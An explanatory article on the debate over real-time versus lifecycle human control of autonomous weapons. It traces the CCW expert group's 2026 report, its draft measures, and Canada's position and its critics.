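# Whether human control of autonomous weapons must be real-time or can be kept across the weapon's lifecycle

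## What real-time control and lifecycle control mean

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. United Nations documents use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The Phalanx gun, for example, has defended warships against missiles since 1980. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how it searches, tracks, fires and checks for a hit without input from its crew during the engagement. Such systems have so far fired mainly at missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Sari, an international lawyer, expects machine learning to extend them to more kinds of targets and places.

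Governments broadly agree that people must stay responsible for what autonomous weapons do, but they disagree about when a person must be able to act. Some call for real-time control, which means a person must be able to approve, change or stop the use of force while the weapon is operating. Others support lifecycle control, in which people keep a weapon under control through their decisions at every stage of its life, from design to the review after use, whether or not anyone can act at the moment of force.

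The same attack can meet the standard for lifecycle control and fail the one for real-time control. Suppose a crew launches an armed drone with orders to search a strip of land for air-defence radars. Seventy minutes later the drone finds a radar and dives on it, and nobody has touched the controls since launch. An officer judging whether the drone was under human control would look for different evidence under each standard. For real-time control, the officer would check whether the link to the drone worked, what the operator could see, and how many seconds the operator had to refuse the strike. For lifecycle control, the officer would check the test records, the legal review, and the order that set the search area, the hours and the kind of target.

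### Where states discuss the question

Most diplomacy on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. The treaty has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so any one party can block an agreement, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report. The parties began holding informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which despite its name consists of state delegations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), other organisations and academics also take part.

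From 2024 to 2026, the GGE worked under Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch on successive drafts he supplied, known as the rolling text. Its mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch gave this account to the committee preparing the CCW's next review conference, as recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

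In November the review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The 2026 text is therefore a common reference and has no legal force of its own. Just before the adoption, Türkiye put on record that the elements create no new legal obligations.

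### Which weapons the 2026 text covers

Paragraph 25 of the report (document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 in the UN disarmament office's list of the group's papers, UNODA 2026) sets out what a lethal autonomous weapon system is. The chair called the paragraph a "working characterization", a more modest term than "definition", and delegations disputed it until the last day.

In September 2025 the draft covered weapons that can "select and engage a target" without human intervention, and whether to add "identify" was among the most debated issues of that week's session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a civil-society record of the talks. The chair restored the word for the next draft, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Each added function narrows the definition, because a weapon must perform all of them to be covered. By 5 June 2026 the draft, which Sari quotes,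 described "a combination of one or more weapons and functionally integrated technological components" able to "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operating the system".

On the last day the chair read out how the group understood the paragraph, and this is the best guide to its meaning. The United Nations transcript of that meeting is machine-made and unofficial, so it may contain small errors of wording. The chair said that the operative words were "is capable of" and that they governed everything after them. Whether the paragraph covers a weapon therefore depends on what the weapon can do. Delegations had proposed using the purpose for which a system was designed, or its primary function, but the group did not take up those proposals. An air-defence gun with an automatic mode therefore counts as an autonomous weapon even when its crew fires it by hand.

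The paragraph also excludes a weapon from the characterisation when people have determined the specific target, or specific group of targets, that it is to engage. The chair's example of a specific group was a particular formation that the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack had identified. A weapon is still covered if people have only described a set of possible targets or their characteristics and left the system to work out which objects to strike. So a missile sent against one column of tanks that staff officers have found on a video feed is excluded, while a missile told to strike any tank of a certain type in the next valley is covered.

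The missile looking for any tank relies on a target profile, the set of sensed features (a shape, a heat pattern, a radar signal) that makes the weapon treat something as a target. People write that profile, so Sari points out that "selecting a target" is ambiguous. If it includes a person's choice of category, then target selection is never wholly automatic. If it means only finding an instance of the category, the machine does all of it, but only because the definition leaves out the human part. He proposes that a definition should rest less on the words that join the functions, such as "and", and more on how the operator and the system divide the work. This seems right for anyone judging a real case, since you can't tell from a list of functions, however joined, how much the planners knew.

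The boundary is unclear in places. At the opening of the last session, the chair said he preferred "specific group of targets" to "group of specific targets" because the latter would treat every member of the group as an individual target (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, transcript of the first day). So staff officers apparently need not pick out each vehicle in a column, as long as they have picked out the column. But if two tanks leave the column and three lorries join it while the missile is on its way, the chair's explanation doesn't settle whether the missile is still engaging the group that people determined.

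The United States draws a similar line in its policy, Directive 3000.09, which Sari cites. It classifies a weapon as "semi-autonomous" if the weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

A weapon can lack real-time control without being autonomous. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, and many guided missiles cannot receive commands after launch, but neither is an autonomous weapon if a person chose what it would hit. A person who fires a shell knows the target when giving up the power to change the outcome, while a person who launches an autonomous weapon with no communications link knows only a description of the target. The case for real-time control of autonomous weapons rests largely on that missing knowledge, and the case for lifecycle control rests on the claim that good design, testing and planning can make up for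 it.

### Four things people mean by control

Part of the quarrel comes from the word "control", which speakers use for at least four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What a person does while the weapon operates | What happens if the person does nothing | Real-time control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant steering | Guides the weapon to its target | The weapon goes nowhere useful | Yes |
| Approval of each engagement (human in the loop) | Accepts or refuses every target | The weapon holds its fire | Yes |
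| Supervision with a power to stop (human on the loop) | Watches, and can halt the weapon | The weapon fires | Yes, while the link works and time allows |
| Limits set beforehand, with no link afterwards | Nothing, since planners fixed the target profile, area and duration before launch | The weapon fires within its limits | No |

An engagement here means one use of force against one target. Approval and supervision both put a person in front of a screen, but if that person is distracted, overloaded or asleep, the engagement still goes ahead under supervision and not under approval. Supervision therefore demands more of the operator, who has to notice a mistake and intervene before the weapon uses force.

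A weapon can also lose human supervision during a flight. If jamming cuts the link, the weapon continues under the limits its planners set, unless its designers made it turn back or disarm when it loses contact. An investigator who reads "human on the loop" in a manual therefore still has to find out what the operator could do in the last minute before impact.

Paragraph 25 does not cover a weapon that needs constant steering or cannot fire without approval, because a person intervenes in every engagement. Under the chair's reading of "is capable of", the paragraph covers a weapon that requires approval in one mode but can fire independently in another. States writing rules for autonomous weapons are therefore also writing rules for weapons that crews may operate under close control most of the time.

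Delegations often mean different things by "constant control". A government that rejects it may be thinking of a person steering the weapon or watching it continuously, while a government that wants real-time control may be asking only for a working stop switch. At the last GGE session, Singapore objected to a proposed phrase about people keeping the capacity to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". It said the phrase implied constant control, and gave the example of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds.

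Lifecycle control includes limits set beforehand, but it can also include real-time control. If a navy tests its missile-defence gun, submits it to legal review, trains the crew and keeps a sailor beside the stop switch, the sailor is the real-time part of its lifecycle control. Without the sailor, the navy still has lifecycle control, but only the limits set beforehand constrain the gun during an engagement. States disagree about whether that is ever enough, and for which weapons.

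### The stages of a weapon's life

The term "lifecycle" is vague unless its stages are named. Canada named them in its *Commentary by Canada on the operationalization of the Guiding Principles*, a response to principles that the GGE endorsed in 2019. The list below follows Canada's order and adds one stage, operation after release, to cover real-time control separately.

1. Research and development. Engineers choose the sensors and decide which features can make up a target profile.
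2. Procurement. Officials write the requirements, including whether the weapon needs a communications link and a way to abort.
3. Testing, verification, validation and accreditation. Testers check that the weapon meets its specification and that the specification suits the intended use, and an authority formally accepts the result.
4. Legal review. Government lawyers examine whether the armed forces could use the weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, requires this of its parties for every new weapon.
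5. Training. Commanders and operators learn what the weapon does well and where it fails.
6. Operational deployment. Commanders decide to send the weapon to a particular theatre or unit.
7. Target selection. Planners choose a target or a category of targets, and settle the area and the time.
8. Weapons release. Someone activates or launches the weapon.
9. Operation after release. The weapon searches and engages. A person may approve, supervise or stop it, or may have no means of doing so.
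10. After-action review. People compare what happened with what they expected, and correct the weapon or the way they use it.

Canada's list, which it offered as examples and did not claim was complete, goes straight from weapons release to after-action reviews. Elsewhere in the same commentary, Canada names "operational control" among the activities for which people are accountable, so it did not overlook the time in between. But the list alone includes no one who could stop a weapon after release.

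The stages also don't always happen in order. A weapon whose software is updated after a bad result goes back to testing and perhaps to legal review, and the same unit may go through planning and release many times in a week.

Both camps support work at the early stages. The ICRC, which wants far tighter rules than most military powers do, told the GGE in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft's requirements on testing, predictability and reliability were essential to meaningful human control. The African states in the group also asked for measures across design, development and use, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening day. A person with a stop switch can do little with a weapon whose behaviour nobody has measured. The camps still disagree about whether work at the other nine stages can justify having no person in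 control while the weapon is operating.

### The law that control has to serve

Diplomats and lawyers tie control to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, because its rules require judgments about particular attacks. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other two rules.

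These legal rules apply to each attack, and an attack may contain several engagements. A commander who releases one weapon against a group of vehicles may be responsible for a single attack that contains five engagements.

The timing of human control matters because of the duty to verify targets. Sari points out that proportionality applies only to attacks on military objectives, so verification has to come first. A commander who has not finished verifying the target when the weapon takes off cannot have finished weighing the harm to civilians either. Both steps can be complete before launch if people chose the specific target, but if they chose only a category of target, the weapon may encounter the actual object an hour later, beside a school or in an empty field.

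The ICRC has told the GGE that the law does not necessarily require direct human control of the weapon. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of the debate on control, its delegate said that IHL requires people to control the weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack". They must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. This gives lifecycle control a respectable legal basis, since a planner can limit effects by narrowing the area, the hours and the targets. But the requirement is demanding because effects arise in one place at one time, which leaves little room for a general assurance that the weapon did well in trials.

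### Where the two ideas come from

The demand for human control over each attack goes back to Article 36, a British weapons policy organisation named after the treaty provision on legal review. In April 2013 it published a short paper on British policy towards autonomous weapons, then usually called killer robots. The British government had already promised that its weapons would remain under human control. Article 36 wanted to know what kind of control the government meant and over what, and it called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

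"Meaningful" was meant to rule out an operator who presses a button without knowing what the weapon will hit, and "individual attacks" was meant to rule out a single authorisation for a whole campaign. People now often use the phrase to mean that a person can act at the moment of force, but the 2013 wording does not require that. A planner who knows the place, time and target could claim to control an individual attack without watching the weapon carry it out.

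Two Dutch advisory bodies, one on international affairs and the other on international law, argued in a joint report of October 2015 that human control can be meaningful even if no one can stop an attack once it is under way, which they assumed would be the case with autonomous weapons. They described these as weapons that select and engage targets matching predefined criteria after a human decision to deploy them. People would be outside the narrow loop of selecting and striking targets, but they would still be in what the report called the "wider loop", where commanders set the criteria for targets, choose the weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and decide to go ahead. The two bodies accepted the demand for meaningful human control and used the phrase in the report's title.

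In the wider loop, people still made their decisions mainly when planning an attack. In a paper for the GGE in August 2018, the United Kingdom extended the idea to the weapon's whole life. It listed what it called human-machine touchpoints, the occasions on which people shape what a weapon does. These ran from national policy and research through testing, legal review and training to the attack itself, and the United Kingdom argued that control came from all of them together. Eight years later, its delegation made much the same case, telling the group's last session that too narrow a focus on "a single point in the lifecycle" risked missing an important category of governance and control.

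The GGE first agreed on a form of this idea in 2019, when it endorsed by consensus the eleven Guiding Principles reproduced in Canada's commentary. Under Principle (b), people remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, and states should consider this responsibility across the weapon's entire life cycle. Under Principle (c), people and machines may interact in different ways and at "various stages of the life cycle" to ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. The quality and extent of this interaction depend on factors including the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

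Both camps can accept Principle (c), which helps explain how it gained consensus. It does not use the word "control". It allows for interaction at various stages without ranking them, and it leaves open whether a person must be involved at the moment of force. The group's 2023 report went somewhat further. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it said that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and should train operators adequately. A planner who expects to be unable to intervene once the weapon is flying would rely on limits on targets, duration and scope. Canada accordingly says that control may be direct or indirect, and may come before or during an attack.

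## What Canada's interpretation says and leaves open

Canada interprets human control as extending across a weapon's full lifecycle, and holds that this does not require real-time control of every system in every case. This is a paraphrase, and a partial search of Canadian statements did not find the original. Its forum, date and exact words are therefore unknown, and different wording could change some of what follows. The paraphrase fits Canada's commentary on the Guiding Principles, which accepts control exercised before an attack.

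### The rule Canada rejects

Canada rejects a universal rule that human control of a weapon must be real-time. It could still demand real-time control for particular weapons, places or targets without contradicting itself.

The words "system" and "case" allow for exceptions that depend on the weapon and exceptions that depend on the circumstances. A government might decide that a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles never needs a person to approve each engagement. It could also decide that an armed drone needs an operator with a working link when it flies over a town, but not when it hunts for radars along an empty coast. The position as paraphrased doesn't specify which kind of exception Canada has in mind, or who would decide that a weapon or a setting qualifies.

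Governments with very different policies could therefore endorse Canada's interpretation. One might require a person's approval for everything except missile defence, while another might waive real-time control for everything except attacks in cities. An officer could learn from the interpretation that a drone may sometimes fly without a link, but not when.

Canada denies that a person must always steer a weapon, approve each engagement or supervise it, but it could still require any of the three for a particular weapon. Its position matters more for weapons that have limits set beforehand and no link to a person afterwards. If people can control a weapon even when nobody can act at the moment of force, then such limits, backed by testing, review and training, must sometimes be enough, though this does not mean Canada has accepted that they are enough in general.

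All this assumes that Canada's "real-time control" includes a stop switch. If Canada meant only steering or unbroken watching, it would be giving up much less. Türkiye used narrower wording just before the GGE adopted its report in September 2026. Its delegate said, according to the United Nations transcript, that references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. A sailor who watches a gun and can switch it off is not exercising constant direct control. Türkiye's wording would therefore still allow a rule that every weapon must have a stop switch, but Canada's position would not if "real-time control" has the wider meaning.

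Türkiye also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Canada can hold its view of control without opposing such an instrument, because a treaty could require real-time control for some weapons and accept advance limits for others.

### Canada's earlier statements

Canada first announced a position on banning these weapons in December 2019, according to a paper from the Balsillie School of International Affairs. In a mandate letter, which lists a minister's tasks, the prime minister told the foreign minister to "advance international efforts to ban the development and use of fully autonomous weapons systems", as quoted by Mines Action Canada, a disarmament organisation.

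Whether that instruction fits Canada's present position depends on what "fully autonomous" means. If it covers any weapon that searches and attacks with nobody able to intervene, Canada set out to ban weapons that it would now sometimes accept. If it covers only weapons with no human involvement at any stage, the two positions are consistent, but the ban would cover almost no weapons, since people design, buy and launch all of them. Canada could also have meant weapons whose users set no real limits on target, place or time, in which case it could seek to ban those and still accept a drone confined to one kind of target in one small area. Whichever meaning was intended, the letter gave a minister a diplomatic task and did not set rules for Canadian forces.

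In its 2017 defence policy, Canada promised "appropriate human involvement" whenever its armed forces use weapons or other systems that can kill. The Government of Canada's *Canada Commentary on the Guiding Principles* (2022), which responds to the GGE's principles, explains that Canada meets this standard through national legal reviews of all weapons and strict adherence to IHL "throughout the lifecycle of the weapon". Canada takes "involvement" to include human judgment and human control.

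Supporters of either standard can cite that explanation. Canada wants people involved "in the use of force", which seems to refer to the attack itself. But the first safeguard it names is legal review, which government lawyers normally finish before anyone plans a particular attack. Adherence to IHL is closer to the moment of force, because commanders must verify targets and weigh civilian harm for each attack. "Involvement" is also broad enough that it could cover a commander who exercises judgment by studying the target area and deciding to launch, even if the commander can't control anything afterwards.

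In 2024 the Government of Canada sent the United Nations its views on General Assembly resolution 78/241. It supported the two-track approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. That approach is compatible with refusing to impose one rule on every system, since states could require more human control for some regulated weapons than for others and ban those that no amount of preparation could make acceptable. Canada also drew attention to algorithmic bias, such as gender bias, in the development phase. Such bias is a good reason to pay attention to development, because an operator with ten seconds to approve a strike will hardly notice that engineers trained the system on skewed data.

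Canada also objected in 2024 to removing human involvement from part of the life cycle. That objection is harder to reconcile with its present position, because operation after launch appears to be part of the life cycle.

The defence department's artificial intelligence strategy creates the sharpest tension, because it requires lethal applications to always retain a human in the loop. If that means a person must approve each engagement, the strategy requires real-time control in every lethal case. The two positions are still consistent if Canada holds its own forces to a stricter rule than it thinks human control requires in general. Canadian crews then could not launch a drone that picks its own targets without a link to an operator, but Canada would not say that an ally who launched one had necessarily lost control of it.

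The department may also be using "loop" more loosely, to mean what the Dutch advisory bodies called the wider loop of planning and launch decisions. That reading would remove the contradiction, along with most of the protection that the phrase appears to offer. Someone assessing a Canadian weapon would need to see the engagement procedure, and in particular whether the weapon fires if the operator does nothing.

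### Canada at the last GGE session

Canada spoke about time and human decisions on 1 September 2026, during the debate on paragraph 25, which excludes weapons whose specific target or group of targets people have determined. The chair had proposed adding the condition that people must also have determined "the moment of engagement". The United Kingdom preferred "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "timing of attack". According to the United Nations transcript, Canada supported the British wording because it would help with "the temporal considerations", but could also accept the American wording.

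Each condition added to the exclusion keeps more weapons within the characterisation. Suppose staff officers find a column of tanks and launch a missile that will take forty minutes to arrive. If they need only have chosen the column, the missile falls outside the characterisation. If they must also have determined the circumstances of the engagement, they would have to settle matters such as where the column will be when the missile arrives. So Canada treated the gap between a human decision and the strike as important, as do those who call for real-time control. The wording it supported would address that gap through what people determine beforehand, without requiring that anyone be able to intervene.

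Israel opposed the chair's addition. Its delegate argued that the important question is who determines the target, and that people have already made the critical judgment once they determine it. Singapore doubted that anyone could meet the British condition. Its delegate said a state can determine only the intended or expected circumstances in which a weapon engages, not the exact ones, because the weather may change or the enemy may act. Singapore suggested that planners should "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack". When the chair explained the paragraph on the last day, he mentioned neither timing nor circumstances.

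Singapore's objection is a problem for Canada's wider position as well as for the drafting. If planners can only anticipate the circumstances, any decision made before launch rests on a forecast, which becomes less reliable the longer the weapon flies.

Canada took a broad view of which weapons the paragraph should cover. It supported using "force" instead of "lethal force", which it considered clearer and closer to IHL. It also wanted the word "can" before "identify, select and engage".

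On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft of the whole report. According to that day's United Nations transcript, Canada's delegate said that the text had "found its landing zone" and that Canada could accept it as presented. Canada had amendments it could have proposed, but it asked others to seek only the changes strictly necessary for consensus. The chair had set aside the paragraphs on the human role for informal talks that evening, so Canada accepted the draft before those talks. Its acceptance is good evidence that it could live with the draft's treatment of human control, but not that it thought the treatment ideal. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) includes some measures that planners could carry out before launch, such as limits on duration and area.

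### Involvement at every stage, or enough in total

"Control across the full lifecycle" can mean that people must be involved at every stage, in whatever form suits that stage. It can also mean that people must be involved enough overall, so that thorough human involvement at some stages makes up for a lack of it at another.

The drone that hunts for radars with nobody at the controls might well count as under human control if human involvement is judged in total, because of the work people did before launch. It would not count if people must be involved at every stage, since nobody is involved after release. Canada's objection to removing people from part of the life cycle favours requiring involvement at every stage.

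But a strict requirement of involvement at every stage is hard to combine with Canada's position. If someone must be involved while the weapon operates and can affect what it does, that person has real-time control, which Canada says a weapon does not always need. Someone who only watched a screen, with no power to intervene, would satisfy the word "involvement" without having any control over the weapon.

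Canada's list of stages has no entry for operation after release. Planners take part in target selection when they choose the kind of object the drone will attack, and someone takes part in release by launching it. People are therefore involved at every listed stage, even though nobody can reach the drone after launch. The two meanings give different answers only if the time between launch and impact counts as a separate stage. The list was only a set of examples, so it doesn't settle whether Canada would count that time as a stage.

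A different problem with counting total involvement is that nobody has a unit for adding it up. A legal review and a stop switch do different jobs, and a crew can't learn from more hours on the test range whether a bus has just stopped beside the radar. A government that relied on the total could also defend almost any weapon by pointing to how much work went into it.

A better test would be whether someone with good enough information had already made the decisions that a person would otherwise have had to make during the flight. Planners may have done so if the drone is searching open sea where only enemy warships carry the radar in question, but they probably have not if the search area includes a busy road. Canada could adopt this test without giving up its position, but the position does not require it.

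### The case for flexibility

Speed is the most familiar reason for refusing a universal rule. A crew defending a ship may have only seconds before a missile arrives, and having to approve each engagement could leave the ship defenceless. This is a good argument against requiring approval in every case, but a weaker one against requiring supervision, because a sailor who can't judge each incoming missile may still be able to turn the gun off if it starts firing at the wrong things or an airliner comes into range.

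Accepting a weapon with no real-time control requires another argument, usually about communications. If weapons had to stop whenever they lost their communications link, an enemy could defeat them by jamming the signal. A government might accept that vulnerability near civilians but not in a naval battle, and Canada's position allows this distinction.

A universal rule requiring real-time control might also cover more weapons than its supporters intend. In the debate on paragraph 25, China's delegate pointed out that armed forces have used passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that the operator of such a weapon can't determine in advance exactly when it will engage. He was arguing about the definition of LAWS, but a government that held that human control of any weapon must be real-time would have to explain how this applies to mines, since nobody approves or watches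 a mine's detonation.

The GGE worked by consensus, and before joining that consensus Türkiye made clear how it would interpret the references to control. A text requiring real-time control of every autonomous weapon would probably have failed. That explains why Canada might accept flexible language in Geneva, but it does not justify leaving Canada's own policy equally open.

### Criticism in Canada

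The legal scholar Craig Martin (2026), in *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons*, describes Canada's approach as "studied ambiguity". He credits Canada with supporting a ban on fully autonomous weapons and contributing working papers to the GGE, including one on algorithmic bias. But he criticizes it for having avoided concrete support for negotiating new binding obligations, and for having enacted no meaningful domestic limits on military AI or the development of autonomous weapons.

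Martin calls the ambiguity understandable but thinks the time for it has passed. By March 2026, more than 70 states, over half the parties to the CCW, supported negotiations based on the rolling text. He says forces have arguably already used AI targeting and autonomous weapons with very limited human supervision in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine and, in 2026, the conflict with Iran. He argues that Canada should support the rolling text as the basis for a binding treaty because the text closely matches what Canada has said about meaningful human control and IHL.

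Canada partly met this demand in September, two months after Martin's brief, when it accepted the revised draft, but that did not commit it to a treaty. The argument from alignment is also weaker if Canada and the rolling text agree partly because both leave room for control without intervention at the moment of force. In that case, a treaty based on the text could bind Canada and still leave commanders unsure when a weapon needs a stop switch. Martin's proposal is therefore more likely to clarify Canada's legal commitments than to clarify when humans must exercise control.

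Martin also reports that the ICRC and a growing number of legal academics and policy makers doubt that weapons with little or no human supervision can comply with IHL "in all circumstances". Canada need not disagree, because such weapons might break the law in a crowded town and comply with it on the open sea. Real-time control would then be necessary in the town but not at sea. The remaining disagreement is about how many situations are like the open sea, which Canada's position does not address.

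Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research organisation, has pressed for a clearer and more active policy. Its article *More clarity on Canada’s views on military applications of artificial intelligence needed* argues that Canada must help set international norms. A second article, *Will Canada step up its diplomatic efforts on military AI?*, complains of eight years of "lack of engagement". The writer finds this frustrating because Canada has academics, human rights researchers and companies that want to take part. Martin's account of Canada's work in the GGE suggests that the charge is too broad for autonomous weapons. It may be fairer for military AI as a whole, which also includes software that recommends targets to people.

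A paper from the University of Waterloo claims that Canada has never released a formal position on using or developing autonomous weapons. Given the mandate letter and the commentary, that is hard to accept as a description of Canada's diplomacy. The criticism is more convincing as a call for Canada to publish a rule on which weapons its forces may acquire and when an operator must be able to stop one.

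Mines Action Canada directs its criticism mainly at the CCW, which it says has not matched the ambition of political guidance such as Canada's mandate letter. It wants states to negotiate a binding instrument, "either here or elsewhere", that would include a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force.

Canada defends the CCW while admitting its faults. In October 2025 the foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada (2025), said it was concerned about procedural blockages in the convention but encouraged by the GGE's progress. In a working paper for the CCW, the Government of Canada (2025) praised the group's "productive work". Canada can cite the consensus report of September 2026 to support its patience, though critics can reply that the review conference in November still did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

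Votes in the General Assembly reveal little about when Canada thinks humans must exercise control. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states adopted another that called for negotiations on rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, so Canada did not vote against it. Even a vote in favour would have left Canada free to argue in the negotiations for control without real-time intervention.

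In September 2025, an article in the magazine Policy Options made the most specific Canadian proposal. It urged Prime Minister Mark Carney to rule out any Canadian use of AI-assisted weapons that can pick out and strike people "without a human decision", and to publish a directive on military AI with requirements for testing, controls on engagements and mechanisms for accountability. Canada could adopt this rule without abandoning its interpretation, because the rule concerns attacks on people and does not cover missile defence. But "a human decision" has the same gap as "human involvement". A commander who sends a drone to attack anyone carrying a rifle in a certain valley has made a decision, though not about any of the people the drone will find there. To close the gap, the directive would have to require a person to decide on each human target and specify how long before the strike they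 may do so.

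## What the UN text and national policies require

The GGE's report of September 2026 contains the closest thing to an international standard for human control of autonomous weapons. The report is not binding, but a government following it would have to put the weapon under a responsible chain of command, limit its targets, operating time and area, let only people change its mission, and have some way of ending that mission.

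These measures are easiest to follow in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, because later versions kept the structure but trimmed and renumbered the measures. The evidence for the version the group adopted is the chair's summary from the following week, Türkiye's statement hours before the adoption, and an account by Human Rights Watch. These sources establish what the group kept and cut, but not the exact words, so anyone who has to apply a paragraph should quote it from the final report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

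### How the draft changed

In den Bosch, the group's chair, suggested the rolling text during its second session of 2024, according to the United Nations transcript of his later report to the review conference's preparatory committee. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the version dated 26 November 2024 for the March 2025 session. The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" came to dominate the talks, and in 2025 the chair asked delegations what they meant by it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, his questions included whether the phrase acknowledged that people can sometimes exercise control more indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target", and which features of the context should determine how much control people need, and when.

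The December 2025 draft used the phrase but did not address his point, so governments that rely on planning and governments that insist on a stop switch could both have signed it. The draft said that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the weapon's use and effects comply with international law. A separate part, on precautions before and after deployment, said that states should ensure such control "across the lifecycle".

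Five more versions followed in 2026. The chair circulated a revised rolling text on 5 June, included it in a draft final report on 7 July, and offered additional suggestions on 11 August. A revised draft report came on 3 September, and the group adopted the final report on 4 September, or early on 5 September according to Human Rights Watch. During the last session, delegates and observers cited paragraphs from different versions. For example, Türkiye's comments on paragraph 38(c) on 31 August and Human Rights Watch's comments on part of paragraph 36 the next day were about the same measure.

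| Subject | December 2025 | Draft report, 7 July | Chair's suggestions, 11 August | Revised draft, 3 September | 4 September, before adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requirement of judgment and control | III.6 | 36 | 36 | 35 | 34 or 35 |
| Measures that put it into practice | III.7 | 36(a)–(d) | 38 | 37 | 36 |
| Changes to mission parameters | III.7(C) | 36(c) | 38(c) | 37(d) | 36(d) |
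| Predictability and reliability | none | 39(c) | 40(c) | 39 | cut from the adopted text |

Some of these numbers are inferred from how delegations and the chair referred to the paragraphs. The August suggestions apparently spread the July draft's paragraph 36 over three paragraphs. On 3 September the chair deleted paragraph 34, on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful weapons, so the later paragraphs moved up one place. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", which belongs in treaties, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. By the following evening the paragraphs had moved up again.

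### The measures on judgment and control

The December draft begins with the provision that states should ensure autonomous weapons operate under a responsible chain of command and control. Within that chain, a person should assess the legal obligations, particularly those raised by the effects of the weapon identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Before launching the radar-hunting drone, a commander would have to consider what it will do if it finds a radar beside a clinic. The draft sets no time for the assessment, so a commander could finish it before take-off. The draft also included a call for "due regard for ethical considerations", which the final report omits.

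Under the draft's second measure, those responsible for using the weapon must be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately by restricting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake on its own. This measure is backed by a prohibition on using any autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires in the circumstances.

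No version under discussion specified numbers for these limits. A planner who restricts a drone to six hours and 400 square kilometres has literally set limits, but an investigator would have to ask whether anyone could foresee what the drone would encounter within them.

The December draft also confined the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", but this limit was dropped before July. The ICRC asked the group to restore the second part as a restriction to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are military however they are being used. It asked for this because other objects can change status. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but they may have left by the time the weapon strikes. A planner can rely on a target description written before launch only if it stays true, and the restriction would have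 limited autonomous weapons to targets whose descriptions usually do.

Under the third measure, the weapon must not be able to modify its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A drone may presumably fly round a storm, but it may not add lorries to its list of targets because it has learned that lorries often travel with radars. It is less clear whether a drone that finds nothing may widen its search by two kilometres. On 3 September the chair switched to "material" throughout, saying that terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" is also ambiguous, but a commander can avoid most of the ambiguity by listing, before launch, the settings the weapon may never change.

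Deactivation is the measure most relevant to real-time control. The December draft says states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Because of the "and/or", a drone that no operator can contact satisfies the measure if it destroys itself after a set time. A timer ends the mission, but it doesn't let an operator stop a drone that is diving at the wrong object. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises the July version in similar terms, as an ability "to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon, which leaves the same choice open.

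It is unclear whether the text makes these measures mandatory. In the December version, states "should" take them. On 31 August Türkiye complained that several paragraphs had drifted from "should" to "must", though it welcomed the more descriptive framing of these measures. On 4 September it listed paragraphs that used "must", and the paragraph with these measures was not among them, though Türkiye said the list was incomplete. The measures probably remained guidance on how to meet a legal requirement, and a state could argue that it met the requirement in another way.

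### The sentence about constant control

According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate objected on 31 August that the latest draft of paragraph 36 had dropped a clarification that human control does not imply constant direct human control. Türkiye wanted the clarification restored.

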